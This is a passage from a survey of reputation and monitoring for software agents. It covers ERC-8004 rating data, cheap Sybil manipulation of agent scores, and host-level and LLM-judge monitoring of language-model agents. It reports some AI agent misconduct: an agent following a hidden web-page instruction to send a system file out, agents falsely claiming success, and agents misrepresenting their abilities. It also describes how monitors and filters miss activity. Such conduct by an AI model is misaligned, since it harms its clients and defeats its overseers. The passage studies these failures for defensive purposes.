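The registry does not observe agents' conduct. It never receives the research agent's summary and has no norm to compare it with. A bad summary appears in the record only if a client notices the fault and reports it truthfully. The detection rate and the false alarm rate therefore depend on the reviewers, and nobody has measured them.

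Under this arrangement, clients can rate an agent without its maker adding any code, even when the agent isn't running. A client's maker has to add code only if the client will submit ratings.

The first draft of ERC-8004 required every client to register, and required an agent to authorise a client to rate it when it accepted that client's task. These rules would have kept out strangers with a grudge, though an agent could still have authorised fake clients of its own. The current version drops both requirements, so anyone can complain about an agent without its permission, whether or not they are an honest customer.

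### What the records contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the two working registries on Ethereum, BSC and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026, for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* BSC and Base are blockchains that run the same kind of contracts as Ethereum for lower fees.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
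| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most registrations are placeholders, and so are many of the rated agents. On Base, 11,800 rated agents (41%) had no link to a registration file at the end of the period, so a client could not have learned from the registry how to contact them.

On Ethereum, fewer than 5% of agents had any rating. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David reported a similar result from a separate count up to 9 June: 95% of agents had no client on record. Readers replied that most dealings between agents happen off the blockchain, so an empty record doesn't prove that an agent is idle. This is a fair objection to measuring activity with the registry, but it doesn't help a client that has to judge an agent from the registry.

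### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that the mean rating must meet before a client can rely on it, and conclude that it meets none.

Ratings can be meaningfully averaged only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets developers invent tags and choose scales so that the registry can hold anything from star ratings to response times. On Ethereum, 19 ratings carry the tag "review". Their median is 4 and their upper quartile is 86, presumably because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. The mean, 36.5, is meaningless on either scale. On Base, 732 entries tagged "revenues" average about 1,640. Clients can filter by tag, but that doesn't help when reviewers use the same tag differently.

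A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the score at will. The contract accepts any value up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, an attacker can move the mean to any target τ by submitting the single value

v* = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. In the file-sharing network of Grizard and colleagues, no single verdict could change a score by more than 0.02.

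Capping values at 100 would prevent this attack but not a slower one. The number of top ratings needed to raise a mean from m to τ would be

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

Xiong and colleagues find that the median agent needs one extra rating to reach a target of 90, and that between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, need five or fewer. By the formula, one rating is enough only for an agent already close to the target, such as one with two ratings averaging 85. An agent with four ratings averaging 70 would need eight. The numbers are low because agents have few ratings, and often good ones.

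Each rating must reflect a real interaction. The share of ratings that cite neither a payment nor a task is 98.7% on Ethereum, 100% (rounded) on BSC and 99.3% on Base. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses, and that these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may still have used the agents they rated, because a service can be free and a client can pay in other ways. In the standard's discussion thread, one developer describes companies whose payments a custodian signs with its own key, so the address that pays may not be the company's own. But a reader of the registry cannot identify the genuine customers among the other 94% of Base reviewers.

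Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than the manipulator can earn from it. At the median gas fee, one rating costs $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base, and one is enough to manipulate the median agent's reputation. At the Base price, somebody could have written all 122,798 ratings on that chain for about $330. Xiong and colleagues compare this price with the x402 payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. The median agent with such payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating. An attacker would not necessarily gain that much by changing a score, so the ratio somewhat overstates the incentive to manipulate. The low median also means that there has so far been little money to steal from most of these agents' customers.

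Among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.05, practically none. One might expect a higher correlation if the scores reflected an agent's quality. However, nearly all the BSC scores were between 90 and 100, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the scores hardly varies.

### Tracing reviewers to a common source of money

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party runs to look like many independent participants. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but it identifies owners only by address, so an owner can create a second wallet and use it to rate the agent.

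A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay for gas, and somebody usually has to send it. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil reviewers. They traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same wallet. They also joined groups across blockchains when one address had funded reviewers on several of them. They excluded smart contracts as funders because many unrelated people may receive money through the same contract.

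| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one such rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BSC and Base, removing the flagged ratings therefore leaves most rated agents with no score. For agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, Xiong and colleagues compared scores before and after the removal. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised these agents' scores by a median of 11 points, and by a median of 15.9 points among those with a valid file and a declared service. This looks like paid praise for agents that clients might hire. But on BSC the flagged ratings had lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base the median difference was 0.2. The flagged reviewers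 on BSC and Base may have been testing software or trying to create activity.

The groups' behaviour supports the suspicion of automation. On BSC, one wallet was the first to fund each of 20 reviewers, who submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Of these ratings, 73% were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of these were 100.

### Possible errors in the flags

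Sharing a funder is weaker evidence than writing thousands of identical ratings. Many people buy their first coins on an exchange, and exchanges send coins from a few large wallets, so two strangers who use the same exchange could have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues don't say whether they excluded exchanges' wallets, and they give no false-positive rate.

If the method catches every coordinated reviewer but also flags half of the independent ones, the Rogan–Gladen correction puts the true share of coordinated reviewers at 47% on Ethereum, 18% on BSC and 81% on Base. The one-half rate is only an assumption, but it shows that the share on Base would stay high even if the method made many such errors, while the other two would change a lot.

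The ratings on BSC are better evidence than the share of reviewers, because the group of 20 wrote about three-quarters of all ratings, whatever the status of the other 56 reviewers. But that group rated only 312 agents, and 3,356 agents lost all their feedback when Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings. At least 3,044 of those agents lost their feedback because of other flags, for which the evidence may be weaker.

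On Base, 770 ratings include a proof of payment, and the method flags 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same share as among ratings without proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a self-declared proof is no sign of a genuine review, since anyone can fill in that field. However, 669 of the 770 ratings cite payments that they found on the blockchain, all but one made through a single marketplace's escrow account, so at least 612 flagged ratings cite a real payment. The published figures don't show whether those flags are correct. The reviewers may have copied other people's receipts or paid themselves, but they may also be real customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded, in which case the flags are wrong.

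Coordinated ratings can also be honest. Common tags on Base include "contractrisk" and "counterparty", and a company that scans every agent for risks might well use many wallets and reuse the same few scores. It would be wrong to count its ratings as hundreds of separate opinions, but deleting them all would go too far. Counting each coordinated group as a single reviewer would leave the affected agents with a score, and clients could see that it came from one source.

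The method also misses some reviewers. A single operator funded 80 wallets through one smart contract on Base. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing else afterward. This is probably the clearest case of coordination in the study, but the main count excludes it because the money came through a contract. An attacker who knows the method could fund wallets this way to avoid being counted.

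The exact share of Sybil reviewers is therefore uncertain. The mixed scales, the missing evidence and the price of a rating would make the mean unreliable even if every reviewer so far had been honest.

### Repairs and the response

Singh points out that the standard never claimed to make reputation impossible to fake. Its designers warn that an unfiltered mean is open to Sybil attacks, require readers to choose their reviewers, and expect outside services to calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues answer that the services that were supposed to judge the reviewers do not exist yet, and that any such service would have to work from the same ratings. They propose six changes:

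- a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that searches can hide placeholders;
- a list of tags that fixes the unit, range and direction of each;
- a summary based on the median or a trimmed mean, with limits on values and on each reviewer's influence;
- a verifiable payment or task behind each rating, or at least separate counts of ratings with and without one;
- a cost that rises with a rating's influence, such as a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses;
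- a default Sybil filter that groups reviewers by funder or proven identity and limits each group's influence.

They leave building and testing these changes to future work. Some of the changes would achieve little on their own. A median resists a minority of false ratings, but the average rated agent on Base has only about four ratings, and an attacker with five wallets can outnumber four honest reviewers for little more than a cent in rating fees. Requiring payments would make this more expensive, but an owner who pays its own agent gets back everything except the fees. The last two proposals matter more because they address how cheaply one party can pose as many. The filter would have the same weaknesses as the flags, though, and could treat all the customers of one exchange as a single reviewer.

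Xiong and colleagues disclosed their findings to the team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving the team's comments. They don't report the comments or say whether the team intends to adopt any of the changes.

### The cost of cheap names

Better ratings would not settle what happens when an agent abandons its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem. In its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Each name's history is public, but anyone can take a new name for free, and players sometimes cheat by mistake.

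If everybody treated newcomers well, a cheat could change its name after each betrayal and lose nothing. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly at first, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". A cheat that changes its name is treated badly again, so cheating is unprofitable if this treatment loses it more than it gained by cheating. Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than this one, so when people can change their names freely, sustaining cooperation involves some mistreatment of newcomers.

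Minsky and Ungureanu's query budgets and the scrip system's tokens work as dues of this kind because newcomers start with none. Such dues deter cheating only if newcomers can't fake them. With ERC-8004, a cautious client can refuse to deal with unrated agents, but a cheat returning under a new identity can give itself five top ratings on Base for about 1.4 cents in rating fees.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. The first is an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive and lets others trust newcomers, but keeps out people who expect to earn little. The second is a free pseudonym that its holder can't replace. An issuer gives each person one name for a given setting, and encryption prevents the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom. For software agents, the limit of one name would have to apply to the person or company behind them, since one company may have good reasons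 to run hundreds of agents.

The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can also sell it. The rating history goes with the token, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it, and Singh advises clients to check for changes of ownership. An agent can also start again by moving to another chain, because ratings stay on the chain where clients submitted them. Under a proposal called *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, an agent could link its identities on several chains, and penalties would remain with the combined identity even after the agent removed a link. The agent could still register a new identity with no history.

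### When a good reputation is worth more spent than kept

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when the fear of losing a reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. In the model, a reputation has a level F, which is how good the ratings are, and a maturity M, which is how much evidence supports them. Together these determine v(F, M), the amount of business clients entrust to the agent. An honest agent chooses how much effort to put into its work, which affects its future reputation. At any point it can instead take part of the money entrusted to it and start again from a worse position.

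In simplified notation, misconduct pays if

g + W₀ − κ − s > W(F, M),

where g is the immediate gain, W(F, M) the value of carrying on honestly, W₀ the value of carrying on from the worse position, κ the direct cost of getting back into business, and s any deposit that the agent loses.

Suppose an agent handles $100 a week, earns $5 of it as profit, and could steal $50. If it steals the money and then needs eight weeks to attract customers under a new identity, it gives up $40 in profit and comes out $10 ahead. If it needs twelve weeks, it gives up $60 and comes out $10 behind, so it does better to stay honest. (This leaves out κ and treats later profits as worth as much as immediate ones.) If false ratings bring customers back after one week, the agent gives up only $5 and comes out $45 ahead. Cheap false ratings therefore distort the scores and weaken the punishment for getting caught.

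A better reputation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer to deal with. The agent has more future profit to lose by cheating, but clients also entrust it with more money that it could steal. Which effect is greater depends partly on how quickly the agent could rebuild its reputation under a new identity and how much it values later income.

A deposit can make dishonest work unprofitable. In the example with an eight-week recovery, a deposit of $20 turns the $10 gain into a $10 loss. With a one-week recovery, the deposit would have to exceed $45. Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest work more expensive, because they tie up the agent's money, and that this can change how much effort an honest agent puts in. The model leaves false ratings for a future extension, so its agents have to earn their reputation through past work. On ERC-8004 an agent could buy a reputation, so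 the model probably overstates how effective reputation would be there.

### Limiting the loss

A client can also limit how much money it could lose because of a false score. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which agents trust one another up to a fixed amount of money. A payment goes through only if one or more chains of these trust links can together cover it.

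Suppose A and C are honest, and each trusts B up to $10. B is malicious and creates four more identities, which trust one another up to $1,000. Every payment from an honest agent to B or its other identities must use one of the two $10 links, so the honest agents can have at most $20 at risk in total. Creating more identities would not raise this limit unless honest agents extended trust to them.

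A payment involves four steps:

1. A program outside the blockchain finds a route of trust links from the client to the provider.
2. A smart contract checks that every link has enough trust available, makes the payment and reserves that amount on each link.
3. The client reports how the job went.
4. A positive or neutral report releases the reserved trust for later payments, while a negative one uses it up permanently.

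Despite the limit, a provider could serve many clients well and then cheat them all, because satisfied customers create new trust. Its total gain could not exceed the trust that honest agents had extended at that point, whereas a high ERC-8004 score does not limit what a client might pay.

Malicious clients can also use up trust that others need by giving honest providers negative reports. AgentValve therefore limits the length of a route and requires an attacker to pay honest agents before using their links. With routes of at most four links, an attacker can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays them.

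To start the system, Zhang and colleagues assume a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, that extend the first trust. A new provider can pay one of them to obtain its first link, which is close to the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick discuss. Relying on TrustRoots also reintroduces a trusted party, much as Grizard and colleagues needed one to deploy their controllers. If a TrustRoot were dishonest, the guarantee would no longer hold as stated.

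Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on artificial payments and a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. With up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. The test confirms that the program does what the proof requires, but it doesn't measure how much trust real agents would extend or how many honest payments the system would refuse because no route had enough capacity left.

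AgentValve also demands more than ERC-8004 does. Clients must send their payments through a contract that can refuse them, which is the gateway position on the scale of demands. The reserved trust is settled only after the client reports on the job or a timeout passes. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum prices, which is reasonable for a $50 job, but the median paid agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had received only 70 cents in total.

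## Recording language-model agents from outside

An ERC-8004 rating depends on a client noticing and reporting a fault. It is often better to observe an agent from the computer that runs it, because the agent needs the operating system to open a file, start a program or contact another machine. A monitor at the operating-system level can log these events without any code from the agent's maker, which puts it at the second position on the scale of demands.

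Many current agents use a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text, to decide what to do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries it out with a tool such as a web search, and the result goes back to the model. The model often runs on its provider's machines, so its plans reach the agent's software as text over the network. Anyone who can read that traffic can see much of what an older agent would have worked out inside its own code. Reading the traffic is still non-intrusive by Grizard and colleagues' definition, although it exposes far more than their controllers did.

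### What AgentSight captures

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses eBPF. This Linux feature runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event happens. The monitor collects two streams of data.

AgentSight records the text that passes between the agent and the model. Agents encrypt this traffic, so AgentSight reads it on the agent's own machine, just before encryption or just after decryption. It also records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they connect to. A filter keeps only the system events that come from the agent's process or its descendants.

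AgentSight then links each reply from the model to the actions that followed, using three signals:

- lineage: the action came from a process that the agent started, directly or through other processes;
- timing: the action happened within a short window after the reply, between 100 and 500 milliseconds;
- matching text: a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the action.

If a reply contains a command to open report.txt, and a descendant of the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, all three signals agree. But the signals often won't agree. A script that the model wrote may run for an hour and open files that no reply mentions, and an agent that receives two replies at once may act on both within the same window. Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish" what caused what, which seems too strong because they elsewhere call the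 method heuristic.

Finally, a second language model reads the linked events and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

### Cost and tests

Zheng and colleagues timed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with the monitor and three times without it. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured AgentSight's overhead on similar tasks, with five runs each.

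| Task | Without monitor | With AgentSight | Overhead | Overhead in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets average 2.9%, so the slowdown is clearly small. The individual figures are less certain, because Bao and colleagues also found that compiling was 0.1% faster with one version of their own monitor than with no monitor, which can only be noise.

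The evidence on detection is much more limited. Zheng and colleagues present three case studies. In the first, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. In the second, a research agent kept repeating the same failed search. In the third, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events from six coding agents and showed that they sometimes delayed one another by locking files.

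These cases show that a trace can contain the evidence needed to find a fault. They don't give a detection rate, which would require testing many attacks, or a false alarm rate, which would require verdicts on ordinary runs.

Zheng and colleagues also claim that monitoring at the kernel leaves no system action unobserved. Bao and colleagues disagree, because AgentSight follows only the agent's own family of processes and can't connect the agent to what an unrelated program later does with something the agent left behind. Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe labels each file that the agent writes, and a program that opens the file inherits the label. This made tasks take between 4.5% and 8% longer. It worked in two case studies, but Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

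The kernel method does not work for some agents. According to the software's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, AgentSight cannot trace code editors such as Cursor this way. It falls back on the session files that those programs keep, so the monitor relies on the agent's own records.

### Instrumented code and gateway logs

Usually, the agent's developer instead adds code that reports what the agent does. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for these reports. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each tool call. A span is the record of one operation, and this one includes the tool's name and, if the developer chooses, the call's arguments and result. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's identifier and version.

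A span can record that an agent issued a refund for a particular order, whereas the kernel would show only a program writing to a network connection. But the trace contains only what somebody instrumented. Developers have to add code by hand to record tool calls that OpenTelemetry's automatic instrumentation doesn't cover, and a developer with something to hide could leave that code out. The format's conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

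A tool gateway, like AMELI's governors, logs every call that passes through it, and the agent's maker cannot edit that log. The log does not include commands that the agent runs on its own machine, because they never reach the gateway.

| | Host monitor | Instrumented code | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record | The host's owner | The agent's maker | The gateway's operator |
| What it shows best | Programs, files and connections | What each step was for, as the maker describes it | Calls to tools and their arguments |
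| What it misses | Activity on other machines | Anything the maker left out | Anything that bypasses the gateway |
| What the maker must do | Accept the host | Add code | Send calls through the gateway |

The methods can supplement one another. AgentSight can export the model calls it captures in OpenTelemetry's format, and an operator could compare them with the agent's own spans. If a call appeared only in AgentSight's record, the operator would have reason to ask the agent's maker to explain it.

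### From trace to verdict

To decide whether an agent complied with a norm, somebody still has to compare the recorded events with that norm, either by applying a fixed rule or by asking a language model to act as judge.

Fixed rules tend to miss whole categories of fault. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares both methods on 400 recorded runs. Its eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. A rule added afterwards, which required the agent to use its tools in a set order, caught all 50 cases of a wrong tool without flagging any clean run. However, it also flagged 27 of 47 agent episodes that the task's own checker had passed, presumably because those agents had found another acceptable route.

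A language model can apply norms that are hard to express as a test on events, but its errors are harder to predict. The rates below are calculated from counts in *PROBE* (2026), which covers four policies that require interpretation, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which covers agents that remember earlier tasks.

| What the model judged | Cases | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that were correct |
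|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four policies (*PROBE*) | 207 | 90% | 73% | 24% |
| Confidentiality (*Remembering More*) | 855 | 98% | 12% | 39% |
| Authorisation (*Remembering More*) | 855 | 86% | 3% | 68% |

The *PROBE* judge would cause a reputation system to exclude honest agents. It would record violations on 73% of an honest agent's occasions, and the file-sharing network excludes an agent at a violation rate of one third. An observer who knew the judge's error rates could correct for them, but would need about 1,900 occasions to estimate a violation rate of 0.5 to within 0.1, compared with 96 under perfect detection. Two of the paper's authors supplied the human labels, so the measured error rates may depend on how they read the policies.

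Other judges are too lenient. The automated checks that Zhang and colleagues studied on an ordering agent missed most of the agent's faults. An operator therefore can't assume whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient, and has to measure its errors on the norm in question.

Long tasks make false alarms worse. If a judge checks each of n calls separately and wrongly flags a compliant call with probability p, it flags a fully compliant run with probability

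1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

as *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out. The runs in its test had 15 calls on average. At that length, a false alarm rate of 1% per call becomes 14% per run, and 5% becomes 54%. (The formula assumes that the errors are independent.) A reputation system that counts runs needs the second figure in each case, not the first.

Judges can also mistake a confident ending for success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests whether they can tell runs in which an agent falsely claimed success from runs in which it succeeded. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspect than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. On another, GPT-4o reached at most 0.537, and the problem persisted when the judge saw the sequence of calls without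 the agent's prose. Much stronger models are now available, so these scores may be out of date.

### A norm on client data

Suppose an accounting firm runs an agent on its own computer and forbids it to send client data to any address that isn't on an approved list. With O for "ought", as before, the norm is

client(x) ∧ a ∉ Approved → O(¬sent(x, a)),

where x is a piece of data and a an address. The monitor records the following events:

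| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9:58:10 | The agent opens clients.csv | Files |
| 9:58:12 | The agent writes summary.csv | Files |
| 10:00:00.0 | The model's reply contains a command to upload summary.csv to files.example | Model traffic |
| 10:00:00.2 | The agent starts an upload program | Processes |
| 10:00:00.3 | The upload program opens summary.csv | Files |
| 10:00:00.4 | The upload program connects to files.example | Network |

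The address files.example isn't on the list, so that part of the norm is easy to check. Lineage, timing and matching text all link the connection to the model's reply. If the kernel and the monitor are sound, the firm can be confident that its agent started a program that opened summary.csv and contacted an unapproved address.

It is less clear that client data left the building. A narrow rule that flags any process that opens clients.csv and then contacts an unapproved address would miss the upload, because the upload program opened only summary.csv. A broader rule would follow the data from file to file. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses marks to track an agent's influence in this way, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%, and an operator could use similar marks for client data. The agent would get a mark when it read clients.csv and pass the mark to summary.csv, and the upload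 program would get it by opening that file.

The broader rule catches the upload, but a mark doesn't prove that client data moved, since the summary might contain only the number of clients. Cui and colleagues stress that their links don't show a byte-by-byte flow. The agent also keeps its mark, so the rule counts even a train-time lookup at eleven as sending client data. Widening the rule therefore raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

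The firm could ask a language model to read the uploaded file and judge whether the transfer breaks the norm. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 transfers, of which 20 break the norm, and the judge has the error rates for confidentiality in the table above. It would flag about 20 violations and 117 innocent transfers. If 900 of the innocent transfers went to approved addresses, a fixed rule could clear those first. The judge would then raise only about 10 false alarms, and two thirds of its flags would be correct. This assumes its error rates stay the same on the remaining transfers, which are probably harder to judge.

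The model's provider is another recipient the firm might overlook. If the agent passed the contents of clients.csv to its model at 9:58, the provider received client data two minutes before the upload. That was already a violation if the provider isn't on the approved list. AgentSight's evidence would be much stronger here, because it captures the text sent to the model and the firm could find the clients' names in it.

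The reason for the upload is harder to establish. An employee may have asked for it, or the agent may have followed an instruction in a web page. The model may have confused files.example with an approved address, or the maker may have built the agent to leak data. The recorded prompts can help distinguish some of these cases. If files.example first appears in the employee's request, the agent was probably following that request, but if it first appears in a web page, the page is the more likely source. The model may also have written down a reason, but that is more text from the same model, and the trace can't confirm that it was the real reason.

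An agent breaks the norm as written whether it followed an instruction on a web page or an order from an employee of the firm using it. The difference matters a lot for the agent's reputation, because an agent that obeys web pages is a danger to its next client, while an employee's bad order is mostly the firm's problem.

### Carrying the record to other organisations

So far the record is useful only to the firm. For another company to rely on it, the firm would have to turn the trace into a statement that others can interpret and, ideally, check.

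Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a format for such statements. Each check of an agent's work produces an evidence event,

e = ⟨agent, task, regime, outcome, strength, timestamp, integrity⟩.

The regime specifies what the check covered, how it worked and what counts as success. Strength ranks how informative the check is and how well it resists manipulation. Integrity records later disputes, reversals or penalties. In the accounting example, the task could be preparing client accounts, the regime could be a fixed rule applied to a host's log, and the outcome could be a violation.

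The events feed separate "reputation cards" for each kind of work, and a policy engine uses the cards to choose agents, set their access and decide how closely to check them. Chishti and colleagues imagine a critical security audit with two candidates. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and ten security tasks that only an automated scanner checked. Agent β has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with success rates of 88% and 85%, and experts reviewed the audits. Agent β ranks higher on the security cards, although α would probably rank higher on a single overall score.

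This improves on a single number, but splitting the record leaves less evidence on each card. With 30 audits, the margin of error on β's 85% is about 13 percentage points. Strength is also only a ranking, with expert adversarial review above automated tests, so it doesn't show how many automated tests equal one expert review. The ranking may not suit every norm either. For example, an expert who reads the finished accounts would learn nothing about an upload that a simple log records.

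Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation but report no implementation or test. They would keep evidence in ordinary storage and put cryptographic fingerprints of it on a blockchain. The fingerprints would reveal later changes to a record, but not whether the record was false from the start. They leave open how to stop agents and verifiers from colluding, though they suggest assigning verifiers at random.

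More of AgentHub exists. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, describe a prototype registry with three parts:

- a manifest, which declares an agent's abilities, permissions and dependencies;
- evidence records, which link a claim about the agent to the method, inputs and results behind it;
- a log of each version's status, such as active, retired or revoked, to which the registry can only add.

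Each evidence record applies to one version of an agent, so a good record for version 1 would not carry over to a new program under the same name.

Pautsch and colleagues have tested only the search for suitable agents, using eight agents, 24 queries and a separate pipeline based on the agents' published descriptions. A text search ranked the right agent first for 83% of queries and took about half a second per query. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, it ranked the right agent first for only 74% of queries and took 101 seconds per query, though the right agent was slightly more often among the top three. They observed agents misrepresenting their abilities, which is a good reason to prefer outside records to self-description. They still planned to add translation between agent protocols and to test the system against dishonest publishers.

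Neither paper describes a connection to a host monitor like AgentSight. Such a connection may be possible, but someone would have to build it and measure the error rates of the verdicts that pass through it.

### Permission, privacy and gaps

Recording at the host requires the consent of the host's owner, who has good reason to hesitate before giving an outsider's monitor such broad privileges. AgentSight's kernel probes need administrator rights. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool can observe applications without full administrator rights, but it still needs six special privileges, according to *OBI security, permissions, and capabilities*.

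In an open system, the owner is often the agent's maker. A client that hires an agent over the internet sees only the messages it exchanges with the agent, while the maker can record everything and has an interest in a good reputation. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can install a monitor. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and they could make recording a condition of entry and let a third party run the hosts. The third is the open internet, where nobody has the authority to require recording.

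Recording also creates a privacy problem. AgentSight's files can contain prompts, replies, file paths and network addresses, and eunomia-bpf advises users to treat them as sensitive. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and outputs by default for similar reasons, so the record is often not enough to answer a question about content. In the accounting firm, a monitor meant to protect client data makes another copy of it. If the firm then sends the trace to an outside language model to judge, and that model's provider isn't on the approved list, the monitoring itself breaks the norm.

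The firm could keep the trace and publish only the verdict and a fingerprint. Other companies would then learn nothing about its clients, but they would have to trust its verdict. Chishti and colleagues mention two ways to reveal less. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it, take extra computation, and adding random noise to the data weakens the check.

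A log covers only the monitored channels, so it misses any messages that agents exchange elsewhere. A published log should therefore state which machines and channels the monitor covered, so that other companies don't mistake a gap in the log for good conduct.
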